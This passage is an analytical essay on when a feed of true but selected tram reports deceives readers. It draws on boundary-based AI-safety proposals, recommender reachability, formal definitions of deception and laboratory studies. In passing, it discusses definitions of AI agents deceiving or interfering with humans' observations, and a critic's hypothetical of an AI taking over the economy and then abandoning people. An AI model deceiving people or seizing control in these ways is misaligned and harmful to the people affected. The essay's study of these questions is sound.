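The ten reports the reader does see are closer to the advertisement. They are true and arrive on an ordinary screen, and the reader becomes more favourable to the tram, as people usually do after reading ten good things about something. M predicts this as well as it predicts the effect of Feed A, so the gap doesn't grow and B can count as normal perception.

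Dalrymple called this part of the test a weak point of the concept. He wrote that an unprecedented "superstimulus", something far more compelling than anything people normally meet, would pierce the boundary, but that the familiar patterns in advertising are "already pretty bad". One-sided selection is among the most familiar patterns. If more platforms ran feeds like B, a model fitted to typical human interactions would predict their effects better, and B would pass more easily.

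Any test that starts at the reader's eyes must also give the same result for feeds B, C and D, because they show identical reports. Anyone who thinks B intrudes and D doesn't needs a test that covers more than what appears on the screen.

### Harm without piercing, and boundaries that cover everything

Critics in the same discussion doubted that any boundary definition could keep people safe. In one commenter's example, Bob tries to hurt Steve by creating minds that Steve would care about and hurting them, without ever telling Steve. Nothing inside Steve's boundary changes, so every model of it predicts as well as before. A rule could forbid this, but the commenter expects a clever AI system to find gaps that no human would think to close.

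A feed can harm a person in a more ordinary way, without piercing their boundary. If Feed B sways the vote, a resident who never opens the app still has to live with the result.

Another critic suspected that every definition would make the boundary either so narrow that someone could easily be tortured or destroyed without it being touched, or so wide that other people would have to cross it constantly. The critic gave the example of someone who claims their whole US state as their membrane. With boundaries that wide, people would need implied consent for almost everything, and that consent, rather than the boundary, would determine what was allowed. In the reader's case, a narrow boundary permits Feed B, while one wide enough to include everything that shapes their opinions would also forbid a neighbour from praising the tram.

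One person replied that nobody had proved this for all possible definitions, and suggested giving weight to many boundaries at once, including those of friendships and families, with most of the weight on individual humans. This might help with Steve, whose interests extend beyond his body, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

Another objection is that cells often let viruses in, just as they let in nutrients, so a virus may not have to break through the membrane. The commenter who raised this could not see how to tell the two apart without mentioning preferences, which boundaries were supposed to replace. Critch's requirement that a system preserve itself as a decision-maker suggests an answer, because a virus can wreck the machinery with which the cell decides what to admit. Ten reports about a tram don't damage the reader's ability to decide what to take in, so if Feed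 B is objectionable, it must be for some other reason.

In the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a critic argued that the rule also leads to wrong ethical judgments. In the critic's examples, a surgeon who cuts into a patient crosses a boundary but does good, and an AI system could let people die without crossing one by taking over the whole economy, waiting until they could no longer cope alone, and then ceasing to maintain it. Chipmonk replied that the patient has consented, and that an AI system that breaks a promise of support has stolen something. By that reasoning, a platform that promised balanced coverage and then switched to Feed B would owe its readers more than a platform that never promised anything.

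To account for consent, the definitions would need what Critch calls boundary protocols, which are rules for when a boundary may open. Dalrymple thinks they would improve on his own version, but in the 2024 dialogue he said he didn't see how to work out the mathematics. A protocol might allow ten favourable reports in a newsletter from the tram campaign, because subscribers know what they signed up for, but forbid the same ten reports in a general news feed.

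Dalrymple also accepted that psychological harm needs extra criteria. One suggestion was to stop autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people, by having human-level AI supervisors reject any action that carries a meaningful message. Choosing reports for someone to read probably counts as communicating, so this ban would stop a superhuman system from running even Feed A, but would let a simpler recommender keep running Feed B. Another commenter thought such a ban was not an option because companies and states already use these systems against each other. Dalrymple's other suggestion was the writer Mariven's criterion for deception, which requires a model of what people believe.

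Chipmonk put more of the burden on the person being influenced. If someone's talking distracts you, the best response is usually to become less distractible, although everyone rightly blames a person who blows an airhorn in your ear. Readers can learn to be sceptical of what a feed shows them, but they can't inspect the reports it left out.

### Control over what enters

Two of Dalrymple's verdicts depend on whether people keep control. Free food is acceptable because people can refuse it, and the concrete is probably a violation because they can no longer walk away. One could therefore repair the test by requiring that readers keep control over what enters their feed.

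*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) defines an item as reachable for a user if some permitted change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it. The user's recourse is the percentage of unseen items that are reachable. The paper also measures how difficult recourse is, for instance by how many ratings the user would have to change.

Some items can't reach any user, even though nobody decided to hide them. When a feed has one slot and the recommender scores items by inner products, it can recommend an item only if the item's vector is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the item vectors. An item whose vector is a weighted average of several others is not a corner, so it can't rank first for any user, whatever their tastes.

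Feed B gives its readers no recourse if the ten reports are fixed. If the operator instead uses each reader's clicks to choose ten of the 20 favourable reports, the reader can reach the other ten. Recourse is then 10 out of 30, or 33%, but the reader still can't reach any unfavourable reports. So for a vote, one should measure recourse separately for each side.

Readers of Feed C may have much more control, because the favourable reports only narrowly outranked the unfavourable ones. If the system predicts clicks for each reader individually, someone who ignores a few favourable reports might start to see some unfavourable ones. If it uses one prediction for the whole city, a single reader can change almost nothing. Readers of Feed D can follow some opponents of the tram and will see their posts if the posts are recent enough.

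For feeds with a random element, *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) replaces the yes-or-no question with the highest probability a user can achieve of seeing a given item. In Feed A that probability is 25% for every report, whatever the reader does. Readers of A have access to both sides but no control, so the random draw would violate a rule that required control. A more sensible rule would require a reasonable chance of seeing each side, whether or not the reader can change that chance.

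These early measures cover only one round of changes to a set of ratings chosen in advance. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) extends them over time. In one version, users can rate items however they like, but the system's behaviour determines which items they can rate. This version suits Feed C, where readers in the first round can react only to favourable reports.

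Control separates B from C and D, which the piercing test could not do. But reachability concerns what a user could bring about, and few people would think of ignoring good news about trams to see the bad. The operator of B could also add a "show all reports" switch and hide it deep in the settings. Every report would then be reachable, but most readers would still see the same ten.

### Counting the displaced reports

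The other repair treats a displaced report as a change to the reader's input. One way to do this is to move the boundary outwards, from the reader's eyes to the pool of 40 reports. The abstract model then has to use the pool to predict which reports reach the reader.

If the model treats a feed as a fair draw from the pool, it gives Feed B's ten favourable reports a probability of 1 in 4,588, so its prediction error is log₂ 4,588, or about 12.2 bits. A rival model with an arrow from the operator's rule to the reader predicts the ten reports with certainty, so its error is zero. The gap is about 12.2 bits, so Feed B pierces the boundary. In Feed A, both models have an average error of about 2.5 bits in predicting the number of favourable reports, so the gap is zero.

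This flags feed B, but it also flags C and D, at the same 12.2 bits each. It would also flag a friend's reading list and a spam filter, since neither is a fair draw. If the model is built on newest-first order instead, the gap disappears for all three feeds. The prediction error is objective once someone has specified the normal channel, but specifying it means choosing a baseline.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines interference by comparing the available actions, so its definition does not need a normal channel. The paper models an AI assistant and a human who share the same goals but may each see only part of the world. An action interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a strictly more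 informative signal. One signal is strictly more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state of the world, but not the first from the second.

By this definition, Feed B doesn't interfere when compared report by report with an even split. A feed of five favourable and five unfavourable reports lacks at least five of B's ten, so nobody could produce B from it. Showing all 40 reports would be more informative, but the feed has only ten places. The operator could, however, state in one extra line that 20 unfavourable reports also exist. Anyone could delete that line to get Feed B back, so the feed with the line is more informative. If adding the line has no downside for the reader, leaving it out is interference.

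The definition can also separate B from D, because it covers what each rule would have shown in other circumstances. Suppose the pool might instead have contained ten favourable and 30 unfavourable reports. Feed B would still show ten favourable ones, so users can't infer the pool's balance from that number. Feed A would show an average of 2.5 instead of five. Running B instead of A is therefore interference on the question of balance. Whether D interferes depends on whether opponents would post more often if they had more reports to share.

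Interference isn't always wrong, since Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes interfere to pass on something more important that only the assistant knows. The assistant may also have reason to leave out information if the person makes more mistakes when given all of it, so a digest of ten reports could serve a reader better than all 40.

They also avoid calling interference deception. A person who knows the assistant's policy will be less certain but can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that their probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Readers who know that the operator of B picks only favourable reports can allow for that. Most readers of a feed don't know its rule, and those who take the ten reports at face value will think the case for the tram is stronger than it is.

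## When a selection of true items deceives: the theory

Every report in Feed B is true, so its operator can deceive the reader only through the choice of reports. Philosophers generally accept that people can deceive without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday to catch a thief. It also describes palters, which are true statements made to suggest a falsehood. Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship" is one, because it was true in the present tense, but he wanted people to believe there had never been such a relationship.

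Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan drew two distinctions in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977). Deception is positive if the victim gains or keeps a false belief, and negative if the victim loses a true belief or never acquires it. Someone who causes one of these results deceives by commission, and someone who allows it deceives by omission. Together, the two distinctions give four possibilities for the tram reports.

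| | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The operator shows ten favourable reports, and the reader concludes that nearly all reports are favourable | The reader already thinks so, and the operator leaves the mistake alone |
| Negative | The operator filters out the report on rising costs so that the reader won't learn of it | The operator has the report on rising costs and never adds it to the feed |

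The bottom row is a weak basis for a complaint about Feed B. The reader gets the same ten reports whether the system filters a report out or never adds it, so commission and omission are as hard to separate here as doing and allowing were. Some philosophers also deny that keeping people ignorant is deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes not knowing the capital of Estonia from thinking that it is Riga.

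The reader of Feed B falsely believes that the reports on the tram are overwhelmingly favourable, when they split evenly. The reader may still be right about the tram itself, which may turn out to be worthwhile. Thomas Carson describes a similar case in his book *Lying and Deception* (2010). A speaker asserts a claim he is convinced of on a solemn occasion, but leaves out some serious reasons to doubt it so that the audience will think the evidence is strong and unambiguous. Carson concludes that withholding the counter-evidence is attempted deception. James Edwin Mahon, reviewing the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, agrees that the speaker attempts to deceive, but thinks the deception lies in the false impression of the evidence, not in the withholding. On either view, the operator of Feed B could sincerely believe the tram is worthwhile and still deceive the reader.

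Under a narrower definition in the encyclopedia, the operator might not count as a deceiver, because a deceiver must bring about the evidence on which the victim relies. Andrew deceives Ben by getting him to read a book claiming that there are vampires in England if Andrew wrote the book, but not if someone else did. The operator of B wrote none of the ten reports but did produce the proportion that are favourable, and a reader who is impressed that all ten are favourable is relying on that proportion as well as the text.

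### Withholding, half-truths and what a feed conveys

Mahon writes in *Secrets vs. Lies* that most people think keeping secrets is generally permissible and lying is generally wrong. The operator of B would therefore prefer to describe the missing reports as kept private.

Carson thinks that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption and doesn't tell her client. Mahon objects that a client's expectation can't show what the adviser intended. With a feed, it isn't even clear what the user expects. Someone who opens a page headed "All today's tram reports" expects all of them, while the name For You suggests little more than items the user may like. Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that silence may even be a lie when people can take it as a communication.

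A half-truth differs from silence because the speaker says something. LibreTexts' *Telling Only Half the Truth*, part of a logic textbook, defines a half-truth as using selected information to sway someone's opinion. This definition fits Feed B but not C or D, whose operators aren't trying to sway anyone. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* distinguishes partial truths from both deception and withholding information, so calling Feed B a half-truth doesn't settle whether it deceives.

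Cohen (2018) argues in *Manipulation and Deception* that many ways of causing false beliefs with true information are manipulation and not deception. He gives the example of a shop that adds 3% for credit cards but describes the difference as a discount for cash. Many customers will wrongly conclude that the shop is cheaper than a neighbouring one that gives the same accurate information. For Cohen, deception requires communicating a falsehood, which can be an implicature, meaning something that competent listeners would normally understand from what the speaker said.

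Under this account, whether Feed B deceives depends on how competent users understand its display of ten reports. If they take it to mean "this is what people are reporting about the tram", the operator has conveyed a falsehood. If they take it to mean only "here are ten reports", the operator hasn't, and users who draw conclusions about the other 30 have made the mistake themselves.

But Cohen's explanation of the difference makes Feed B look more like deception. He argues that manipulation interferes with how people judge, while deception leaves their judgment working normally and gives it the wrong data. The reader of Feed B can reason well from the ten reports, but the reports are not the fair sample the reader takes them to be.

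The classification matters morally to Cohen because he considers the duty not to communicate falsehoods a negative one. A duty to ensure that others judge soundly would be positive, and he thinks such duties are weaker or don't exist. So the dispute about acts and omissions becomes a dispute about what a feed conveys.

### How far ten reports can move a reader

Bayes's rule makes it possible to calculate the effect of treating a selected sample as a fair one:

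new odds = old odds × P(evidence | line worthwhile) / P(evidence | line not worthwhile)

Suppose each favourable report multiplies the odds that the line is worthwhile by 1.25, each unfavourable one multiplies them by 0.8, and the reports are independent. All 40 reports together leave the odds unchanged, because 1.25²⁰ × 0.8²⁰ = 1. Ten favourable reports alone multiply the odds by 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.31, which takes a trusting reader from 50% to about 90%.

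A reader who knows the operator's rule should stay at 50%. Feed B would have shown ten favourable reports whether or not the line was worthwhile, so both probabilities in the formula are 1. This assumes that ten favourable reports would exist in either case. If a poor line would have produced that many only half the time, seeing ten doubles the odds and raises the reader's estimate to 67%.

If all ten reports repeat one consultant's forecast, they aren't independent and count as a single report, so even a trusting reader should go no higher than 56%.

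Most readers neither trust a feed completely nor know how it selects items, but even a slight suspicion should grow quickly when the reports are all favourable. The multipliers 1.25 and 0.8 imply that a randomly chosen report has a 5/9 chance of being favourable if the line is worthwhile and a 4/9 chance if it isn't. Ten favourable reports in a row would then occur by chance 0.28% of the time for a worthwhile line and 0.03% of the time for a poor one. A reader who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the operator always shows such a run should be about 87% sure of it after seeing one.

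| What the reader assumes | Belief after ten favourable reports | Belief after eight favourable and two unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| The reports are a fair sample | 90% | 79% |
| There was a 1% chance that the operator always shows this mix | 55% | 74% |
| The operator always shows this mix | 50% | 50% |

An operator who wanted to sway slightly suspicious readers would therefore do better to include two unfavourable reports. So outsiders can't measure how misleading a feed is by how one-sided it looks. Experiments can test whether real readers correct for selection in this way.

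Partial filters are easier to correct for than complete ones. The post *Algorithms of Deception!* describes a program that observes outcomes numbered 1 to 4 and reports some of them to an audience, always accurately. It reports every 4 but only a fifth of the other outcomes. Fours make up 1/16 of the outcomes, but an audience that takes the reports at face value will estimate 1/4. Anyone who knows the rule can multiply the number of other reports by five and get the right answer. Feed B's readers can't do this because they see no unfavourable reports, so they have nothing to scale up. Knowing the rule keeps them from drawing a false conclusion, but they still don't know what the missing reports contain.

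The post then imagines the program as a loyal, sincere person who protests that every report was true. This person has no intent to deceive, but the audience's plans have still failed. The post therefore suggests defining deception without reference to intentions, as communication that systematically makes a listener's predictions less accurate, even though the listener's methods work well on honest reports.

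### Mariven's criterion

Mariven (2026), in *A Criteron for Deception*, gives a formula for a similar idea. Alice deceives Bob with a message s if she expects it to move his view of the world further from hers:

E_A[ KL(p_A ‖ q_{B|s}) ] > E_A[ KL(p_A ‖ q_B) ]

Here p_A stands for Alice's probabilities, q_B for the probabilities she thinks Bob has now, and q_{B|s} for those she thinks he will have after the message. E_A is an average over her uncertainty about Bob. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another:

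KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The divergence is zero when the two agree, and its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Suppose the operator of B has read all 40 reports and is at 50%. Before the feed, the reader is also at 50%, so the divergence is zero. Afterwards the reader is at 90.3%, and the divergence is:

0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.903) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.097) ≈ 0.52 nats

An operator who expects this deceives the reader.

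Mariven also gives a version based on surprise, in which Alice deceives Bob if she expects the message to make him more surprised to learn the truth as she understands it. The two versions can give different results. A patient who describes strange symptoms to a cardiologist may expect the cardiologist to become confident of a diagnosis that the patient currently thinks unlikely. The gap between their views grows, but the patient expects the cardiologist to end up closer to the truth. Only the version based on surprise correctly implies that the patient is not deceiving the cardiologist.

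Whether Feed B deceives depends on what its operator believes. An operator who is 80% confident in the tram expects the feed to bring the reader closer to that view, since the divergence falls from 0.19 to 0.05 nats. Above about 74% confidence, the operator doesn't deceive the reader about the value of the line, even with the same ten reports.

But a confident operator who has seen the pool can still deceive the reader about the reports, as in Carson's case. Suppose the reader initially thinks it equally likely that 20 or 36 of the 40 reports are favourable. After seeing ten favourable ones, a trusting reader will put the probability of an even split at about 1 in 1,377. The operator knows the split is even, and can expect the reader's surprise on learning the truth to rise from 0.69 to 7.23 nats.

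Software can meet the criterion without human-like intentions. According to Mariven, the criterion applies to any system that models the world, models how other systems model the world, and uses both models to decide what to show those systems. Feed C's software predicts clicks. A large click predictor might contain something like a model of what readers think, but the ranking rule doesn't compare that model with any estimate of whether the tram is worthwhile. Feed D sorts posts by time, so it doesn't need to model anyone.

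One could instead treat the company as the sender. Once the staff behind C or D have checked the results and expect readers to overestimate the case for the tram, continuing to show the feed meets the criterion, even if nobody wanted that effect. Until they check, both feeds misinform readers without deceiving them, which unfortunately gives companies a reason not to check.

### Damage to beliefs and damage to decisions

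*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) measures deception by the listener's regret, which is how much worse the listener does after the communication than they would have done by acting on their earlier beliefs. "Worse" can refer to outcomes, accuracy of beliefs or both, so a false impression can count as deception even if it doesn't lead to a worse decision. The measure covers omissions and misleading truths as well as lies, because it doesn't depend on whether each statement is true.

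Suppose a reader gains one point for voting the right way on the tram, loses one for voting the wrong way and gets nothing for staying at home. If the line really has an even chance of being worthwhile, a yes vote scores zero on average, so Feed B distorts the reader's belief without making their expected outcome worse. If a wrong vote instead loses two points, the reader would have stayed at home without the feed, but with it they vote yes and lose half a point on average.

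To find out which measure fits ordinary judgments, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive the speakers were in 1,500 interactions. In conversations about selling a house, the ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with damage to beliefs and 0.34 with damage to outcomes. Ratings also correlated more strongly with damage to beliefs in conversations with a nutritionist (0.25 against 0.17) and in small talk between colleagues (0.37 against 0.26). People apparently count the false belief itself as part of the deception. But the lower correlations leave most of the variation in the ratings unexplained, and none of the scenarios involved a feed.

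*Deception and Damage (2023)*, a set of slides by economists, connects the two kinds of measure. It considers people for whom each possible truth has one correct action, but who differ in how much they gain from taking it. By its measure, one belief is more deceptive than another exactly when it is more damaging across all such people. For a yes-or-no question, the more deceptive belief is the one that puts higher odds on the wrong answer.

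If the tram line is a mistake, raising readers' confidence in it from 50% to 90% doesn't change the votes of those who would have voted yes anyway. But it changes the vote from no to yes for anyone who values a correct no between one and about nine times as much as a correct yes. An operator who doesn't know the readers' priorities therefore can't assume that a false impression is harmless.

### Whether deception needs an intention

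Many philosophers hold that nobody can deceive by accident, though some, including Chisholm and Feehan, disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Carson would say that Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him. If he is right, the operators of C and D also mislead their readers without deceiving them, at least until the operators find out what readers conclude.

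For software, the requirement needs a test that doesn't depend on looking into anyone's mind. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli defined an agent's incentives to signal to another agent or deceive it. They used causal games, which are diagrams showing which decisions and events influence which others and what each agent is trying to achieve. Ward and colleagues then defined deception itself in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Roughly, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the first agent doesn't believe.

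Under their test, an agent intends an effect if the effect is a reason for its choice. Suppose the effect were guaranteed whatever the agent did. If some other choice would then serve the agent just as well, the agent made its original choice in order to bring about the effect.

If readers were certain to think the reports favourable anyway, the operator of Feed B could show any ten, so the operator intends the false belief. Feed C's ranking would stay the same if the belief were guaranteed, but any other ranking would be just as good if the clicks were guaranteed. So the software intends the clicks and produces the false belief as a side effect. Feed D's fixed sorting rule has no goal, so the test does not apply to it.

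Feed C's classification could change if its software maximised clicks over months instead of only predicting the next one. People who come to like the tram may click more often on favourable reports next week, so such a system could gain clicks by changing their minds. The false belief would then be a means to more clicks, and so intended.

This definition and Mariven's differ on staff who know what Feed C does to readers, regret it and keep the feed running for the clicks. Such staff deceive under Mariven's criterion, which requires only that they expect the effect. Under Ward and colleagues' definition they don't, because they would be just as happy with the clicks if readers drew the right conclusion. Mariven doubts that human intentions are clear enough to define deception by, since people often decide only afterwards whether they meant a consequence they foresaw.

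### Why sceptical readers should force disclosure

Economists have asked whether selection can mislead readers who expect it. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom studied a seller who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. If the buyer knows what the seller can disclose and treats whatever is missing as bad news, the seller ends up disclosing everything.

Suppose an independent assessor gives the tram a score of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and a campaigner who wants readers to think well of it can publish the score or stay silent. If the campaigner never published, readers would estimate 2.5, so a campaigner with a 3 or a 4 will publish. Readers then know that silence means a 1 or a 2, and estimate 1.5, so a campaigner with a 2 will publish as well. Silence now means a 1, so the campaigner gains nothing by hiding the score.

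The same reasoning can apply to the 40 reports. Suppose an operator with unlimited space publishes only ten favourable reports, and readers know that 40 exist. If readers count all 30 missing reports as unfavourable, their belief falls to about 1%. The operator will do better to publish all 20 favourable reports. Readers will then correctly infer that the other 20 are unfavourable, and their belief will be 50%, as if they had read all 40.

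But Feed B has only ten places, so even an honest operator must leave out 30 reports. Readers therefore can't assume that every missing report is unfavourable. They could still be suspicious if all ten reports were favourable, but that only gives the operator a reason to include a couple of unfavourable ones.

Readers of a general feed may not know that any other reports exist, either. In the campaigner's case, suppose readers think there is only a 50% chance that the assessor has produced a score. If a campaigner with a 1 or a 2 stays silent, readers who see no score will estimate about 2.17, because the assessor may not have produced one. Publishing a 2 would lower that estimate, so the campaigner still hides it.

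Milgrom's argument also applies only if the seller gains from changing the buyer's mind. The operators of C and D gain nothing from changing readers' minds about the tram, so even the most sceptical readers give them no reason to disclose more about it. Losing clicks might give them one, but only if readers prefer balanced feeds.

### Persuasion by a rule that readers know

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that someone can influence people who know exactly how the selection works. In their model, a sender commits to a rule for what to disclose before learning the facts, and the receiver knows the rule and reasons correctly.

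We can apply the numbers from their example, in which a prosecutor persuades a judge, to the tram if we change the readers' starting belief. Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that the line is worthwhile, and will vote yes if their belief reaches 50%. With no information, they all vote no. If they always learned the truth, they would vote yes in 30% of cases.

The operator instead commits to showing a favourable feed whenever the line is worthwhile and in three out of seven cases when it isn't, and an unfavourable feed otherwise. The favourable feed appears in 60% of cases, and the line is worthwhile in half of those. Readers who see the favourable feed therefore correctly conclude that the line has a 50% chance of being worthwhile, and they vote yes. This doubles the frequency of yes votes, from 30% to 60%, even though no reader misunderstands the rule.

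By Mariven's criterion, an operator who knows that the line is poor and shows the favourable feed anyway deceives the reader, because the feed raises the reader's credence that the line is good from 30% to 50%. By the same criterion, though, the rule leaves readers better informed, since their expected surprise at the truth over all cases falls from 0.61 nats with no feed to 0.42. A definition of deception therefore has to specify whether it applies to a single feed or to the rule that produced it.

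Ranking software resembles this model in one way, because an engineer fixes a rule before knowing the day's reports. But readers rarely know the rule. A programmer can check X's published weights to see how much a reply counts, but can't tell from them how often a poor tram line would produce a favourable feed.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model can, however, be used to detect such ignorance. If readers understand a rule, their possible beliefs after seeing the feed must average out to the belief they started with. Here that average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Feed B moves every trusting reader from 50% to 90%, whether or not the line is worthwhile, which would be impossible if they understood the rule. Honest evidence can also move everyone the same way on a single question, so the test requires comparing beliefs with the facts over many questions. But it doesn't require knowing the operator's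 motives, and it also applies to C and D.

### When selection is silence

Suppose the operator removes all 40 tram reports and fills the feed with football. A reader who had no view about the tram still has none, and Mariven's formula gives the same divergence as before. The operator has stayed silent, which may breach a duty to inform voters, but hasn't used anything in the feed to give them a false impression.

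Silence can mislead if the platform has given it a meaning. If the platform promises to post every report of a rise in the tram's cost, readers will take the absence of a report to mean that the cost hasn't risen. Withholding a report then amounts to telling them something false.

Feed B misleads readers through what it displays, if they reasonably take the ten reports as a sample and the operator expects them to. Putting the same reports under the heading "The case for the tram" would give readers much less reason to take them as a sample. Readers who understood the heading could treat the feed as advocacy and stay at 50%. The missing reports would still be missing, so leaving them out can't be the only thing wrong with Feed B.

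*Misleading by omission*, a paper on research ethics, makes a similar argument about scientists who don't tell participants who funds a study. It finds that respect for autonomy and informed consent can't justify a general duty to disclose funding, so it bases the complaint on an obligation not to mislead participants. The operator of B can likewise reject a duty to inform readers and still have an obligation not to mislead them. That obligation might require only one clear sentence about how the reports were chosen, while a duty to inform could require all 30 missing reports.

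The operators of C and D might also owe readers such a sentence once they know what people conclude from their feeds. "Sorted by clicks" or "newest first" describes the rule accurately, but may not be enough for a reader who doesn't realise that either rule can hide every unfavourable report. If the operators know this and don't correct the impression, they can't say they merely stayed silent, because they are still showing readers the reports that create it.

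## Laboratory experiments on how people read selected facts

By Bayes's rule, a reader who trusts Feed B and starts with 50% confidence in the tram line should reach about 90% after ten favourable reports, while a reader who knows the operator's rule should stay at 50%. Real people may do neither, and experimenters can test this by showing people a selection, explaining the rule behind it and paying them for accurate answers.

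### Numbers that stay off the screen

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, ran an experiment at the University of Bonn in which participants estimated the average of six numbers. A computer drew the numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others at random if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

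The correction is fairly simple. Someone who guessed high knows that any missing number must be 50, 70 or 90, and should count it as 70. In one task, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110. Their average is 130, but including two missing numbers at 70 each brings it down to 110. The median answer was 120 among the 74 people who saw only the selected numbers, and 110 among the 38 people in a control group who also saw a 70 for each missing number.

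Enke measured the error with a parameter χ:

answer = correct answer + χ × (average of visible numbers − correct answer)

A χ of 0 means a participant fully corrects for what is missing, and a χ of 1 means they ignore it. An answer of 120 in the example gives a χ of 0.5. The first group averaged 0.49 over all eight tasks. Because of this mistake, their estimates earned an expected €6.33, compared with €10.32 in the control group.

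Few participants consistently made a partial correction. About half used a stable method, and 87% of those either corrected fully or did not correct at all. This matters for a vote because average confidence doesn't show how readers are divided. If half of Feed B's readers correct fully and half don't correct at all, their average confidence in the tram is 70%, but half are at 50% and the other half at 90%.

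People might neglect missing numbers because the correction is too hard, or because they never think of them. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since almost 80% of participants could work out the average of numbers drawn only from above 100 or only from below it. Enke also ran a version in which the computer showed four of eight numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct and participants only had to count each unseen number as 100. They still neglected the unseen numbers about as much as before.

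Participants neglected the missing numbers more when the arithmetic was harder, even when those numbers were equally easy to infer. Some participants saw numbers such as 130, 130, 130 and 130, and others saw 150, 104, 148 and 114. In both versions, any missing number had to be a 70, but χ, the measure of neglect, was 0.2 to 0.3 lower in the easier one. A hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced the median χ from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. Enke concludes that for many people the missing numbers never come to mind.

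The hint resembles the one-sentence disclosure that an obligation not to mislead might require of Feed B. It helped a good deal, but Enke's participants had already learned the exact rule and knew how many numbers were missing, while a reader who sees "selected by our editors" above ten tram reports doesn't know the rule or how many reports were left out.

Enke's version with random numbers suggests that readers of Feed A will also treat their ten reports as if they were the only ones. Some will see too many favourable reports and others too few, so their errors should roughly cancel across the city. In feeds B, C and D, the errors are all in the same direction.

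Enke's selection rule is closest to a version of Feed C that predicts clicks for each reader, if people prefer to click on reports they agree with. Both would then show each person more reports that match their existing view. Such a feed could leave the city's average opinion unchanged while driving supporters and opponents of the tram further apart.

### Selection by other people

Unlike Enke's computer, the person choosing what to disclose in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) could gain from a wrong answer. A sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The sender earned more if the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more by guessing accurately. By Milgrom's argument, receivers should take silence as a sign of a very low number, so senders should reveal nearly everything.

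Senders instead revealed the good numbers and withheld the bad ones. This was reasonable because many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender reported nothing, and senders' expectations of how receivers would react were accurate on average. Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback.

Feedback did not help Enke's participants, who learned the true average after each round of practice and kept making the same mistake. The two results may be compatible. A receiver who keeps discovering that silence meant a 1 or a 2 has a simple lesson to learn, whereas someone who learns only that the average was 110 still has to work out why their estimate was too high. A reader of Feed B gets neither kind of feedback, because nobody later shows them the 30 missing reports.

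Selection can also mislead when nobody is trying to influence anyone. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports on an investment game in which people learned from the outcomes of others' investments. Participants showed strong selection neglect, which tended to make them too optimistic. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the results others can see look better than the projects on offer. Like the supporters who fill Feed D with their posts, the skilled investors did nothing to deceive anyone.

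### Misleading with true statements

The operator of Feed B has an aim, and everything in the feed is true, so the closest human equivalent is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) had 80 students play the owners of land that was worth most to a commercial developer. Each student negotiated with a buyer, trained by the researchers, who secretly planned a commercial development. When asked about the plan, the buyer told the truth, lied that it was residential, or gave a misleading answer such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

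| Buyer's answer | Sellers expecting commercial development | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty once sellers knew the plan (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| A misleading truth | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| A lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Misleading with true statements worked almost as well as lying. None of the differences between the bottom two rows is statistically significant, although an experiment with 80 people could easily miss a modest difference. Before they learned of the plan, sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally, so a lack of complaints about Feed B would be poor evidence that it doesn't mislead.

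People who mislead others with the truth tend to judge themselves leniently. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. When a buyer asked about problems, some participants could choose between the truth and a lie, and others between the truth and a remark about how well the car had started the week before. The lie gave them an 80% chance of a sale and the remark only 60%, but 71% of those offered the remark chose it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie. Participants rated the remark as more ethical than the lie, at 4.05 against 2.12 on a seven-point scale. The difference was smaller among 155 people who imagined being on the receiving end of the land negotiation. They rated how unethical each answer was, giving the misleading truth 4.30 and the lie 4.61.

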